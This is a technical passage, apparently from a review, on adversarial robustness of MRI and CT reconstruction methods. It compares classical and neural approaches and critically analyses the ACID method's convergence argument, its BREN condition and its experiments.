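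ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and compressed sensing, and E2E-VarNet slightly less. The team warns against ranking the methods from this, since the search may have come closer to the worst case for some than for others. Small differences would also mean little with only 10 images.

The same study also tested changes that hospitals encounter in practice. When the team switched from fastMRI knee scans to knee scans from Stanford, all the methods lost a similar amount of quality, including compressed sensing, whose settings they had tuned on fastMRI. Compressed sensing was also worse than the networks at preserving small abnormalities in real scans. A hospital that switched to it for fear of attacks, which are unlikely, could therefore miss more lesions in ordinary use.

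### Several coils and higher acceleration

Each coil of a clinical MRI scanner is most sensitive to a different part of the body. Together, the coils provide extra equations for the image, so software can fill in some skipped frequencies without assuming that the image is sparse. CG-SENSE and GRAPPA both do this without a neural network. CG-SENSE finds the image that best fits all the coils' data, and GRAPPA estimates each skipped k-space value as a weighted sum of measured neighbours.

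*Instabilities in Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction with Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) attacked classical methods on fastMRI knee and brain scans. The team unrolled ten steps of CG-SENSE and took a single gradient step, which moved every pixel of the zero-filled image up or down by 1/255 of the brightest value. The change was invisible in the input, but at fourfold acceleration it caused visible artefacts in the output of CG-SENSE and GRAPPA. It also caused compressed sensing to fail, even though the team had made it for CG-SENSE. At twofold acceleration, which is more common in clinics, the outputs of CG-SENSE and GRAPPA barely changed.

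The likely cause is ill-conditioning. At higher acceleration, the coils' data overlap less, so more of the possible changes to the image barely affect the scan data. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage with Tikhonov regularisation, but strong regularisation blurred the image and left aliasing in it. The trade-off between accuracy and stability described in the previous section therefore also occurs in a method with no trained parts.

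However, attacking the zero-filled image exaggerates the instability. Along a direction that the scan shrinks by a factor $\sigma$, CG-SENSE multiplies a change in the zero-filled image by $1/\sigma^2$, but an attacker has to make a change $1/\sigma$ times as large in the measurements to produce it. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the output changes 100 times as much as the zero-filled image but only 10 times as much as the measurements. The team also shows example images rather than average errors. The failures are real, but their size can't be compared with the size of failures caused by attacks on k-space.

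Zhang and colleagues also attacked an unrolled network whose data-consistency step has the same form as MoDL's:

$$x = (A^HA + \mu I)^{-1}(A^Hy + \mu u).$$

Here $u$ is the image from the trained step and $\mu$ is its weight. The whole network failed under attack. When the team passed the perturbation through each part once, the trained step hardly changed it, while the data-consistency step produced major artefacts.

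This fits the formula, which multiplies an error in the zero-filled image $A^Hy$ by $1/(\sigma^2 + \mu)$. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the factor is 50 for $\mu = 0.01$ and about 9 for $\mu = 0.1$. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing trained networks with a larger $\mu$, although they had not tested this. A larger $\mu$ also gives the trained step more influence over the image, which could cause other errors. A single pass also doesn't show how the trained step affects the artefacts in later rounds.

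The finding doesn't apply to single-coil MRI. There the scanner records each frequency at full strength or not at all, so the data-consistency step cannot magnify an error. Deep MRI, a single-coil network, must therefore have failed because of its trained steps.

### A bright spot instead of a blur

All these comparisons measure or judge the damage to the whole image. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, argue that a small false detail can mislead a doctor more than a general loss of quality. They used Genzel and colleagues' code and two of their networks, but changed the attack to maximise the error inside a disk of radius 5 pixels. For each of 50 ellipse phantoms, they tried 64 positions for the disk and kept the perturbation that produced the highest peak.

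The attack on TV typically produced an isolated bright spot, often far brighter than anything in the original. The magnification is the spot's peak divided by the peak of the perturbation, converted to an image by filling the skipped frequencies with zeros. With 17 percent of k-space sampled, or one frequency in six, TV magnified the peak about six times at every noise level. The magnification was about nine times with 11 percent and about three times with 32 percent, so it roughly matched the acceleration factor.

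Compressed sensing's guarantee of exact recovery explains the match. If the noise equals $A\delta$, the data of a single bright pixel $\delta$, then the altered data are $A(x + \delta)$, exactly what the scanner would record from an image that had that pixel. A method that recovers such images exactly must therefore reconstruct the pixel at full brightness. If the scanner records $m$ of $n$ frequencies, filling in the missing ones with zeros shows the same pixel at only $m/n$ of its brightness, so the magnification relative to zero-filling is $n/m$.

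So the spot is a result of TV working as intended, and a method that never produced it would also miss a real spot. The factor of six also depends on measuring peak brightness. By total size, the pixel is only $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times as large as the change in the data.

The networks resisted this attack better, but only when the noise was strong. At 10 percent noise, both networks magnified the peak 1.8 times, compared with 5.7 for TV. At 1 percent there was no clear difference, and at 0.5 percent the networks averaged just over 7, against 6.2 for TV, with large variation between images. The team had trained the networks on noisy data, which makes them smooth away isolated spots. Alaifari and colleagues note that such training also affects how well networks recover detail, so some of their resistance may come from smoothing that also removes real bright spots.

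The guaranteed magnification is largest for a single pixel. For a larger feature, the proof guarantees a magnification of $n/m$ times the ratio of the feature's peak to the sum of its absolute pixel values. For ten equally bright pixels at sixfold undersampling, this is 0.6, which is below 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any magnification. These artefacts show that TV can produce local false details, but a bright dot is much easier to dismiss than a plausible lesion.

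### Why CT gave the opposite answer

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, by Gandikota and colleagues (2023), compared filtered back-projection (FBP) and total variation (TV) reconstruction with four networks on simulated low-dose chest scans. The networks were a U-Net that cleans up FBP images, the direct-mapping network iRadonMap, and two unrolled networks, learned gradient descent and learned primal-dual. To attack TV, the team backpropagated through all 500 steps of its solver.

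The weakest attack could change each reading by at most 1 percent of the sinogram's range, and the strongest by at most 5 percent. The table gives average PSNR in decibels, except in the right-hand column, which gives the largest magnification the team found in 1,500 attacks per method. That magnification is a lower bound on the method's Lipschitz constant.

| Method | Clean data | 1% attack | One shared 1% perturbation, new images | Largest magnification |
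|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 30.4 | 25.2 | 23.3 | 15 |
| TV | 31.6 | 25.2 | 23.3 | 17 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.6 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 30 |
| FBP with U-Net | 35.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 47 |
| iRadonMap | 33.9 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 44 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.7 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 143 |

All four networks beat the classical methods on clean data but did worse than them under attack. Learned primal-dual, the most accurate on clean data, was by far the least stable.

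The fourth column shows a universal attack, a single perturbation designed to harm 100 scans at once and then tested on 100 others. It worked nearly as well on the new scans, so an attacker wouldn't need to know a patient's data in advance. A fixed fault in a scanner could in principle do similar damage, but only if it happened to resemble the harmful pattern.

The individual attacks were too weak, as a comparison with the universal attack shows. On the 100 scans used in the universal search, the shared perturbation lowered TV's score to 22.9 decibels, while perturbations made for each scan separately lowered it only to 25.2. The shared perturbation did more harm to all six methods. A perturbation made for one scan should do at least as much harm as one that has to work for all of them, so the individual searches must have stopped well short of the worst case. They ran for 20 steps each,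 while the universal search made 500 passes through the scans. TV scored higher than the networks in both tests, which makes the ranking more credible than the individual numbers.

Some of TV's lead may come from its solver, though. Stopping an iterative solver early makes it more stable, because the directions that the scan barely measures take the longest to change. If the solver had not converged after 500 steps, part of the stability came from stopping early rather than from the TV penalty.

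Perturbations also transferred between methods differently than in MRI. At the 2.5 percent limit, perturbations made for TV lowered the scores of all four networks to about 17 decibels, slightly below TV's own 18.3. Those made for learned primal-dual lowered that network's score to 3.4 decibels but TV's only to 26.5. The networks therefore seem to share with TV the weaknesses that come from the ill-conditioned CT scan, and to have others of their own.

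Classical methods offered much less protection when the target was a lung nodule. Gandikota and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would change whether a classifier labelled the nodule benign or malignant. They used a classifier trained to resist attacks, because an ordinary one's label might change without any visible change in the nodule. The attack succeeded on all 100 scans for every method, including FBP and TV. At the 1 percent limit, the score inside the target area fell by about 9 decibels for the classical methods and by 13 to 18 for the networks. The rest of the image hardly changed, except with learned primal-dual.

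The classical images were less distorted, but their labels changed just as reliably. The team attributes the label changes to the scan, because images with different labels can fit nearly the same data. No radiologist compared the images, so the changed labels are weaker evidence than changed diagnoses would be.

### Training noise, attack size and the measure of error

The CT results contradict Genzel and colleagues less than they seem to, because that group reports average errors only for other kinds of measurement. For CT, it shows only individual examples, since the attacks took so much computing time.

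Training noise explains part of the remaining difference. Genzel and colleagues added random noise of varying strength to the training data. When they trained ItNet without it, the error on handwritten digits rose sharply at about 15 percent adversarial noise, but the version trained with noise showed no such rise. Gandikota and colleagues' networks were also trained on noisy scans, however, so training noise alone doesn't guarantee stability.

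The strength of the training noise relative to the attack may matter more. Auras and colleagues repeated Genzel and colleagues' 1D test with a similar design and got the opposite result. Under attack, TV's squared error rose from 0.66 to 11.5, while the U-Net's rose from 0.38 to 25.5 and ItNet's from 0.34 to 23.6. Their attack changed each measurement by 0.2, almost seven times the training noise's standard deviation of 0.03. They also trained on 8,192 signals instead of 200,000. Either difference could have hurt the networks without affecting TV, which needs no training.

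Auras and colleagues also question the way most of these studies measure stability. For any convex regulariser $R$, including TV, they derive

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y_1 - y_2\|_2^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax_1 - Ax_2\|_2^2 + D_R(x_1, x_2),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the reconstructions from data $y_1$ and $y_2$. $D_R$, the symmetric Bregman distance, measures how differently the regulariser treats the two images. The inequality holds for any linear scan, however badly conditioned. In this sense classical methods are provably stable, and no comparable guarantee exists for ordinary networks.

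The guarantee mainly prevents strong edges from reversing direction, which is less than a doctor would want. For two-pixel images with TV as the regulariser, $D_R$ is proportional to $(s_1 - s_2)(d_1 - d_2)$, where $d_i$ is the jump between the pixels in image $i$ and $s_i$ is the sign of that jump. An image with a jump of 2 and another with a jump of 20 have a distance of zero, because both jumps go in the same direction. If the scan barely records the difference between them, a tiny change in the data could make a faint lesion look ten times as strong without violating the inequality.

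The sampling pattern can affect robustness more than the amount of data does. Genzel and colleagues repeated their knee test with the fastMRI challenge's pattern, which skips whole lines of k-space and keeps 23 percent of the data. Both TV and a Tiramisu network were less robust than when they had only 17 percent of the data, sampled along radial lines, and both produced line-shaped artefacts. The skipped lines leave certain vertical features close to the null space, so a small perturbation can change them a lot whichever method reconstructs the image.

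In their 2024 review, Heckel and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that either kind of method is more robust. The comparisons above also leave out diffusion models and other generative methods. Gandikota and colleagues excluded them because attacking them takes too much computing power.

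## ACID step by step, and why it should converge

Under attack, total variation breaks an image into flat patches, while a network can add a sharp detail that isn't in the patient. ACID combines a trained network with a sparsity-promoting compressed-sensing step in one loop. Each cycle also compares the image with the scanner's data, so that the data and the compressed-sensing step can correct the network's mistakes. In May 2022, two years after their preprint, Wu and colleagues published two companion papers in the journal *Patterns*, one with the experiments and one with the mathematical analysis.

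The ACID loop is designed to repair existing networks. A researcher can place a trained, possibly unstable network inside it without changing the network's weights.

### One cycle

ACID first gives the measurements $y$ to the network $N$, which returns an image. The sparsity step cleans this image to produce $x_0$. The forward model $A$ then predicts what the scanner would have recorded if $x_0$ were the true image. Subtracting this prediction from the real measurements leaves a residual, the part of the data that $x_0$ doesn't account for. The network reconstructs a correction image from the residual, as if the residual were a scan. ACID adds the correction to $x_0$, cleans the sum and starts the next cycle.

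In formulas, one cycle is

$$q_{k+1} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(y - Ax_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = \Phi^H S_\varepsilon\!\left(\Phi\left[x_k + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,N(q_{k+1})\right]\right).$$

Here $q_{k+1}$ is the scaled residual, $\Phi$ is a transform in which anatomy is sparse, and $S_\varepsilon$ is soft thresholding with threshold $\varepsilon$. Replacing $N$ with $A^H$ would give the classical wavelet algorithm from the first section, with a step size of $1/(1+\lambda)$. ACID's loop therefore differs from that algorithm only in using a trained network, instead of a fixed formula, to turn the residual into an image.

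The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. ACID multiplies the residual by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ before the network and multiplies the network's output by $1/\lambda$ afterwards. If the network's output is proportional to its input, the two factors combine to $1/(1+\lambda)$. In that case, ACID adds 80 percent of the full correction when $\lambda = 0.25$, half when $\lambda = 1$ and 20 percent when $\lambda = 4$.

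Smaller corrections need more cycles, but they can help with a network that overshoots. Suppose the scanner measures a single pixel directly and the network returns 2.5 times the correct value. Full corrections would multiply the error by −1.5 each cycle, so it would grow, whereas half corrections would multiply it by −0.25, so it would quickly shrink toward zero.

The threshold $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the sparsity step simplifies the image. With an orthogonal wavelet transform, the step works as in the first section. With total variation, it needs a substitute, because the jumps between pixels don't determine the image, since adding the same amount to every pixel leaves all the jumps unchanged. Wu and colleagues compare each pixel with each of its four neighbours. If the two values differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the comparison gives their average. Otherwise, it gives the pixel's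 value moved by $\varepsilon/2$ towards the neighbour's. The pixel's new value is the mean of the four results.

For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and take a pixel of 0.50 with neighbours of 0.52, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.90. The comparisons give 0.51, 0.495, 0.50 and 0.52, so the new value is about 0.506. The neighbour at 0.90 lies across an edge and has little effect, so the edge survives. Faint details are less protected. If a single pixel of 0.53 stands in a flat area of 0.50, one pass lowers it to 0.515 and raises its neighbours to about 0.504, so its contrast falls from 0.03 to 0.011. If the detail is real and the scanner recorded it, the loss appears in the next residual, and the network may restore it.

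### Why the residuals need rescaling

As the image improves, the residual soon becomes much fainter than any scan in the network's training set. A network that is accurate on ordinary scans can be useless on such faint data. Suppose the true reading and pixel are both 1, and the network always returns the reading plus 0.01. Its first output is 1.01, an error of 1 percent. The residual is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the network returns −0.01 + 0.01 = 0 as the correction, so the loop never removes the error.

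Multiplying the residual by 100 solves the problem. The network receives −1 and returns −0.99, and dividing by 100 gives a correction of −0.0099. The new image is 1.0001, so the error has fallen by a factor of 100.

Wu and colleagues suggest two ways to achieve this. Engineers can train the network on scaled copies of each example, with the data and the image multiplied by the same number, or build normalisation layers into the network so that it performs equally well on strong and faint data. Wu and colleagues also scale the image to the range from 0 to 1 before the sparsity step and scale it back afterwards, which makes it easier to choose a suitable threshold.

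Rescaling corrects the strength of the residual but not its content. A residual contains positive and negative values left by artefacts, blurred edges and noise, so the correction needed may look nothing like a brain or a knee.

### How ACID differs from an unrolled network

Engineers train all the rounds of an unrolled network together, so memory limits the size of the network in each round. If one round needs 10 gigabytes, ten rounds need about 100, unless the software recomputes some results instead of storing them.

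ACID trains its network once, outside the loop, and then reuses it in every cycle. Because the loop isn't part of training, the network can be as large as the hardware can train. Training also doesn't fix the number of cycles, as it does for an unrolled network, so ACID can keep iterating until the residual is small.

ACID's network is trained to reconstruct whole scans, but the loop then gives it residuals, which it never saw in training. An unrolled network avoids this mismatch because its steps are trained on the kind of unfinished images they later receive. ACID also takes longer per scan, since every cycle runs the full network again. Wu and colleagues expect a network that is already nearly optimal to need only a few cycles, in which case engineers could unroll the whole loop into a compact network.

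### Where the formulas come from

Wu and colleagues designed ACID heuristically and then looked for an optimisation problem that would lead to the same formulas. They chose

$$\min_{x,\,q}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|N(Ax+q) - x\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|y - Ax - q\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|q\|_2^2 + \xi\|\Phi x\|_1.$$

The first term is small when the network, given the data predicted from the image $x$ plus the correction data $q$, returns $x$. The second term is the part of the measurements that neither $x$ nor $q$ explains. The last two penalise a large $q$ and an image that isn't sparse.

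They minimise over $q$ with the image fixed, then over $x$ with $q$ fixed, and repeat. To get simple formulas, they assume that the network's output reproduces the data it came from, so that $AN(q) \approx q$. They also treat $A^H$ as an approximate inverse of $A$ and assume that the network responds to small changes in the same way. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero then gives

$$q + \lambda(Ax + q - y) + \mu q = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\lambda\,(y - Ax)}{1 + \lambda + \mu}.$$

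With $\mu = 0$, this is ACID's formula for the residual. Similar substitutions give the formula for the image, with a threshold of $\varepsilon = \xi/\lambda$.

These approximations are least accurate when ACID is most needed. If $AN(y)$ equalled $y$, the network's first image would already fit the data and ACID would have nothing to correct. Wu and colleagues ignore the difference because the loop should remove it, so the derivation depends on the convergence argument. In single-coil MRI, $A^H$ inverts $A$ only for the frequencies the scanner recorded. In CT, plain back-projection also blurs the image. Wu and colleagues defend the approximation by citing older iterative CT methods, which converge even though each correction uses back-projection. But they say this convergence applies to scans with enough measurements, while ACID is meant for scans with too few.

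Solving the optimisation problem also doesn't require improving the fit to the data. With $\mu = 0$ and no sparsity penalty, setting $x = N(y)$ and $q = y - AN(y)$ makes every term zero. The network's uncorrected output is therefore already optimal, however badly it fits the measurements, and ACID's cycles move away from it. The derivation may explain the form of the formulas, but convergence needs a different argument.

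### The BREN condition

That something else is an assumption about the network, which Wu and colleagues call the bounded relative error norm, or BREN. A network has this property if there is a fixed number $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every image $x^*$ it may have to reconstruct,

$$\frac{\|N(Ax^*) - x^*\|_2}{\|x^*\|_2} \le 1 - \sigma.$$

This means the error is always smaller than the image by at least a fixed proportion. A network that always returned a blank image would narrowly fail, with a ratio of 1, while one that reproduced every image at half its brightness would pass, with a ratio of 0.5.

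The condition is deliberately weak because ACID is meant to work with flawed networks. It therefore doesn't protect small details. Erasing the 5 by 5 pixel lesion in the first section's example causes an error with a norm of 1. If the root-mean-square brightness of the 256 by 256 image is 0.4, the image has a norm of about 102, so the error is only about 1 percent of the image's norm.

Wu and colleagues describe BREN as a special case of Lipschitz continuity. They argue that a network satisfies BREN if it is accurate on its training images and has a modest Lipschitz constant $L$, because it must then also be fairly accurate on nearby images. But BREN doesn't imply Lipschitz continuity. Suppose a network returns 0.9 times any reading below 1 and 1.1 times any reading of 1 or more. Its error is always 10 percent, so it satisfies BREN, but its output jumps by 0.2 at a reading of 1, so it has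 no finite Lipschitz constant.

### How the visible error shrinks

The heuristic proof ignores noise and uses unit steps, which means that ACID passes on the whole residual and adds the whole correction. It begins by splitting the network's first image into the truth and three kinds of error:

$$N(y) = x^* + e_{\mathrm{ob}} + e_{\mathrm{null}} + e_{\mathrm{ns}}.$$

The part $e_{\mathrm{ns}}$ is not sparse, so the sparsity step can remove it, and the proof assumes this removal is perfect. The other two parts look as sparse as real anatomy. Of these, the scanner can detect only the observable part, $e_{\mathrm{ob}}$, because $e_{\mathrm{null}}$ lies in the null space.

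After the sparsity step, the image is $x^* + e_{\mathrm{ob}} + e_{\mathrm{null}}$. The null-space part has no effect on the predicted data, so the residual is

$$y - A(x^* + e_{\mathrm{ob}} + e_{\mathrm{null}}) = -Ae_{\mathrm{ob}}.$$

This is what the scanner would record from the image $-e_{\mathrm{ob}}$. The network should therefore return $-e_{\mathrm{ob}}$, and adding it would cancel the observable error. In practice the network makes a new error, which again has a non-sparse, an observable and a null-space part. By BREN, the new error is smaller than $e_{\mathrm{ob}}$ by at least the factor $1-\sigma$, so each of its parts is too.

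Every cycle repeats this, and the visible error shrinks geometrically. After $k$ corrections its norm is at most

$$(1-\sigma)^{k+1}\,\|x^*\|_2.$$

If the network's relative error never exceeds 20 percent, the visible error is at most 20 percent of the image's norm at first, 4 percent after one correction and 0.8 percent after two.

The null-space errors follow a different course. Each cycle adds a new one, and no later residual contains any trace of it, so the loop never removes the earlier ones. They do get smaller from cycle to cycle, because each is at most a fraction of the visible error that the network was trying to correct. Their sum is therefore finite, and its norm is at most

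$$\|x^*\|_2\left[(1-\sigma) + (1-\sigma)^2 + \cdots\right] = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\|x^*\|_2.$$

If the relative error is at most 20 percent, this limit is 25 percent of the image's norm. At 50 percent the limit equals the norm, and at 90 percent it is nine times the norm. BREN alone therefore guarantees very little about the hidden part of the image unless the network is already accurate.

Wu and colleagues state that their reasoning is "not mathematically rigorous". They acknowledge that it assumes perfect sparsification, among other simplifications, and that an error may remain in the null space. They argue that sparsity alone couldn't remove this error either, and that the network's training rules out many of the wrong images that sparsity would allow.

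The proof also treats sparse images as a vector space in which sparse errors are orthogonal to non-sparse ones. This works if the positions of the nonzero coefficients are fixed and known, but not if they can vary, because the sum of two sparse images may then be less sparse. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one nonzero entry, but their sum has two. In a real scan, finding these positions is a large part of the problem.

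### A pixel that the data cannot correct

Suppose the scanner measures only the first of two pixels, so that $A(a, b) = a$. The true image is (1, 0.5), so the reading is 1. For any reading $p$, the network returns $(0.8p, 0.5p)$. Its first image is (0.8, 0.5), which is too dark in the measured pixel but correct in the other. With unit steps and no thresholding, ACID then proceeds as follows.

| Corrections | Image | Residual | Norm of the total error |
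|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.60) | 0.04 | 0.108 |
| 2 | (0.992, 0.62) | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| 3 | (0.9984, 0.624) | 0.0016 | 0.124 |
| Limit | (1, 0.625) | 0 | 0.125 |

The first residual is 0.2, so the network returns (0.16, 0.10). Adding this correction brings the measured pixel closer to 1 but raises the unmeasured pixel from 0.50 to 0.60. The data fit eventually becomes perfect, but the unmeasured pixel, which was correct at the start, ends up 25 percent too bright. The total error is smallest after one correction and then rises. The residual keeps falling, so someone who could see only the residual would have no reason to stop there.

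The network satisfies BREN at every step. Its first error is (−0.2, 0), about 18 percent of the true image's norm. For each residual $p$, the proof takes the correct answer to be $(p, 0)$, since only the visible error produced the residual. The network returns $(0.8p, 0.5p)$, so its error is $(-0.2p, 0.5p)$, about 54 percent of the correct answer's norm.

Whether BREN holds depends on the choice of target. After one correction, the image is (0.96, 0.60), and it still needs a correction of (0.04, −0.10). The network returns (0.032, 0.020), so its error is 112 percent of the size of the needed correction, and BREN fails for this target. It holds in the proof only because the target there leaves out the accumulated null-space error. The target could hardly include that error, because the residual contains no information about it.

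A slightly different network that returned $(0.8p, 0.4p)$ would give a much better result. The images would be (0.8, 0.4), (0.96, 0.48), (0.992, 0.496) and so on, approaching the true image. This network makes both pixels 20 percent too dark but gets their ratio right, and ACID restores their brightness. In general, a network that returns $(ap, bp)$ leads to $(1, b/a)$ whenever the loop converges. The final value of the hidden pixel therefore depends on the ratio the network has learned, which cannot be checked against the data.

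ACID can also increase the total error. If the network maps $p$ to $(0.8p, 0.9p)$, the first image is (0.8, 0.9), with an error of 40 percent of the true image's norm. The loop converges to (1, 1.125), where the error is 56 percent. BREN still holds, because the ratio for the residuals is 0.92.

Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help in any of these cases. For a network whose output is proportional to its input, $\lambda$ changes the speed of the loop but not the final image, provided that the loop converges and there is no thresholding.

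Wu and colleagues expect the final image to fit the data, be sparse and agree with what the network has learned. Without thresholding, only the first and third conditions apply. The image (1, 0.625) meets both, because it fits the reading of 1 and has the proportions of every image this network produces, but it is still wrong. With more realistic networks, the final image may not even agree with what the network has learned, because ACID adds several network outputs together. Wu and colleagues assume that the sum of two plausible images is also plausible, but mention an alternative in which the network reconstructs the original data and the residual together.

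### Which instabilities the loop can remove

The network that jumps at a reading of 1 is a best case for ACID, which turns this unstable network into a stable method without changing its weights. Suppose the scanner measures a single pixel directly. The network turns nearly identical readings of 0.999 and 1 into 0.899 and 1.1. ACID's residuals are 0.1 and −0.1, and after three corrections the images are 0.9989 and 1.0001. The gap between the outputs has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.001, close to the gap between the readings.

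This works because the jump affects a pixel that the scanner measures. Suppose instead that the network always gets the measured pixel right, but returns 0.5 for a hidden pixel when the reading is below 1 and 0.8 otherwise. Both residuals are zero, so the loop makes no corrections and the jump remains. Deep MRI's damaged heart images contained this kind of error. ACID's only defence against such errors is the kernel awareness of its sparsity step.

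If the hidden pixel is truly dark, the sparsity step can help. It lowers the pixel by $\varepsilon$ every cycle, so a false bright pixel fades away if the network doesn't restore the lost brightness. But the same process also removes a true bright pixel.

In the main example, a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on each pixel eventually leaves the measured pixel 0.0125 below its true value. From then on, each correction adds 0.01 to the measured pixel, exactly replacing what the threshold removes, but only 0.00625 to the hidden one. The hidden pixel therefore loses 0.00375 per cycle and disappears after roughly 170 cycles, so the final image depends on when the loop stops.

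With the network that returns $(0.8p, 0.9p)$, the hidden pixel instead gains 0.00125 per cycle and keeps growing for as long as the loop runs. So with a positive threshold, BREN doesn't guarantee that the whole image ever settles. Such slow drift might not matter in a short run, and real sparsity steps act on wavelet coefficients or jumps instead of single pixels.

### A more detailed analysis

Wu and colleagues also analyse the loop with partial steps and a positive threshold. They take ACID's two formulas as exact and write $s$ for the number of nonzero coefficients in the sparse form of the true image. With $\mu = 0$, the influence of the starting error shrinks by a factor of at least

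$$1 - \frac{\sigma}{1+\lambda}$$

per cycle. If $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$, the factor is 0.6. Thresholding adds a new error in every cycle, so the visible error falls to a floor that depends on $\varepsilon$ instead of falling to zero.

Their final formula limits the network's newest visible error to $\lambda(1-\sigma)\sqrt{s}\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. With partial steps, however, this isn't the whole visible error in the image, because some of the earlier error also remains. The same inequalities limit the whole visible error to

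$$\frac{(1+\lambda)\sqrt{s}\,\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The difference can be large. If the scanner measures a single pixel directly and the network returns 80 percent of the correct value, then with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the newest error settles at 0.0025. The pixel itself remains 0.025 too dark, which is the value the second formula gives.

Both limits go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Wu and colleagues match $\varepsilon$ to the noise level, so clean data would allow a very small threshold and an almost perfect fit. Neither limit covers the null-space part, which the analysis keeps as a separate term without bounding it.

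This analysis is denser than the heuristic proof but no more reliable. It assumes that every coefficient outside the $s$ nonzero ones lies in the null space of $A$, which is false for most scans. In the one-beam scan $y = x_1 + x_2$, the image (3, 0) has one nonzero pixel, but the beam also passes through the other pixel, so changing that pixel would change the reading. The analysis also adds the lengths of two perpendicular errors as if they pointed the same way, so lengths of 3 and 4 would give 7 instead of 5. This mistake is harmless because the next step requires only that neither error be longer than the combined error. Wu and colleagues again acknowledge that the analysis is not rigorous and present it as a way to understand how ACID works.

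### BREN for data unlike any scan

Both versions of the argument need BREN to hold in every cycle, for residuals as well as for complete scans. Engineers can test it on ordinary scans by comparing the network's images with known ones, and Wu and colleagues ran this test on attacked scans. But a good ratio on a complete scan is only weak evidence that BREN will hold in the next cycle, when the network receives only the residual.

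A simple network can satisfy BREN on scans but violate it on residuals. Suppose it multiplies any positive reading by 1.2 and returns 0 for any negative one. For a reading of 1, its error is 20 percent, well within BREN. The residual is then −0.2, and the network returns 0. This relative error of 100 percent violates BREN, and the image stays at 1.2 in every later iteration. Rescaling the residual wouldn't help, because it would still be negative.

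Wu and colleagues' reason for expecting BREN to hold doesn't apply to residuals either. Let $d$ be the distance between a new image $x'$ and the nearest training image, $\delta$ the network's error on that training image, and $L$ the largest factor by which the network magnifies the difference between two images. The error on $x'$ is then at most $(1+L)d + \delta$, so BREN holds if this bound is clearly smaller than $\|x'\|_2$. This condition is easy to meet when $x'$ is a new knee image that closely resembles one in the training set.

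In a later cycle, the image $x'$ that the network should return might have only 1 percent of the norm of a full scan. The nearest ordinary training image would then be about a hundred times larger, so $d$ would be much larger than $\|x'\|_2$. Training on scaled copies removes this difference in size. But if the required correction consists of streaks and scattered edges, it may not resemble any training image at any scale. In that case $d$ is about as large as $\|x'\|_2$, and $(1+L)d$ is at least that large. BREN might still hold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Someone would have to test this on the residuals that the loop produces.

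### Convergence is not stability

If BREN holds in every cycle and the other simplifications are accurate, the argument guarantees that ACID's image comes to agree with clean data. Recovering the true image also requires that no other plausible image fits the same data. Wu and colleagues ensure this by assuming, as compressed sensing does, that $A$ nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors. With clean data and a sufficiently strict form of that condition, however, compressed sensing recovers the image without a network. When the condition fails, the network could add information that sparsity doesn't provide, but the proof no longer guarantees the correct result. ACID may well do better than either method alone in such cases, but only experiments can show whether it does.

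Convergence to the optimal solution doesn't imply stability, although Wu and colleagues write that it does. Their treatment of noise shows why. They split the noise into a part that plausible anatomy could have produced and a remainder that fits no plausible image. They argue that the remainder doesn't affect the final image if $\varepsilon$ is adjusted to allow for it. They add $n^*$, the image that would have produced the plausible part, to the true image $x^*$, so ACID's target becomes $x^* + n^*$.

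An attacker can make $n^*$ large with very little noise. In the earlier scan with the single reading $a + 0.01b$, adding noise of 0.01 to the reading from (1, 0) gives the reading from (1, 1). If both images are plausible, $n^*$ is (0, 1), a false bright pixel. A loop that converged to (1, 1) would still satisfy the convergence argument. Gottschling and colleagues' lower limit on magnification would apply to it as it does to any other method that recovers both images.

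## What the tests of ACID showed

The convergence argument doesn't show that ACID improves difficult scans, so the case for the method depends mainly on experiments. Wu and colleagues claim that ACID stabilises an unstable network placed inside it, and that the whole system, including the sparsity step and the loop, resists attacks designed against it. These two claims need different evidence. They acknowledge that a finite number of good results cannot prove that ACID works in general.

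### Four networks inside the loop

Wu and colleagues tested four networks, first alone and then inside ACID. Ell-50 reconstructed CT scans from 50 views. For MRI, they used DAGAN with 10 percent of k-space, AUTOMAP with 60 percent, and MoDL, which already enforces agreement with the data in every round. They repeated Antun and colleagues' three tests by inserting text into the images, adding tiny perturbations, and supplying more data than a network was trained on. They also added random noise. They concluded that ACID eliminated all three kinds of instability.

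In one comparison, AUTOMAP scored 27.8 decibels alone and 36.0 inside ACID, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 4.1 to 1.6 percent of the brightness range.

A much simpler repair might achieve about half of ACID's 8.2-decibel gain in PSNR. The scanner has measured 60 percent of the spatial frequencies, so an engineer could overwrite AUTOMAP's values there with the measured ones, as Deep MRI's final layer does. If AUTOMAP's error is spread evenly over all frequencies, as white noise is, this would remove 60 percent of the squared error and raise the PSNR by about 4 decibels. An even spread is plausible under attack, because Antun and colleagues found that AUTOMAP's artefacts looked like white noise. Comparing ACID with this repair would help to show how much the rest of ACID adds.

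A reconstruction could also score 36.0 decibels with a lesion missing. In an image of about 128 by 128 pixels, like AUTOMAP's, erasing the 5 by 5 pixel lesion from the first section's example would account for only a quarter of the squared error at that score. The inserted text therefore tests small details better than the average score does.

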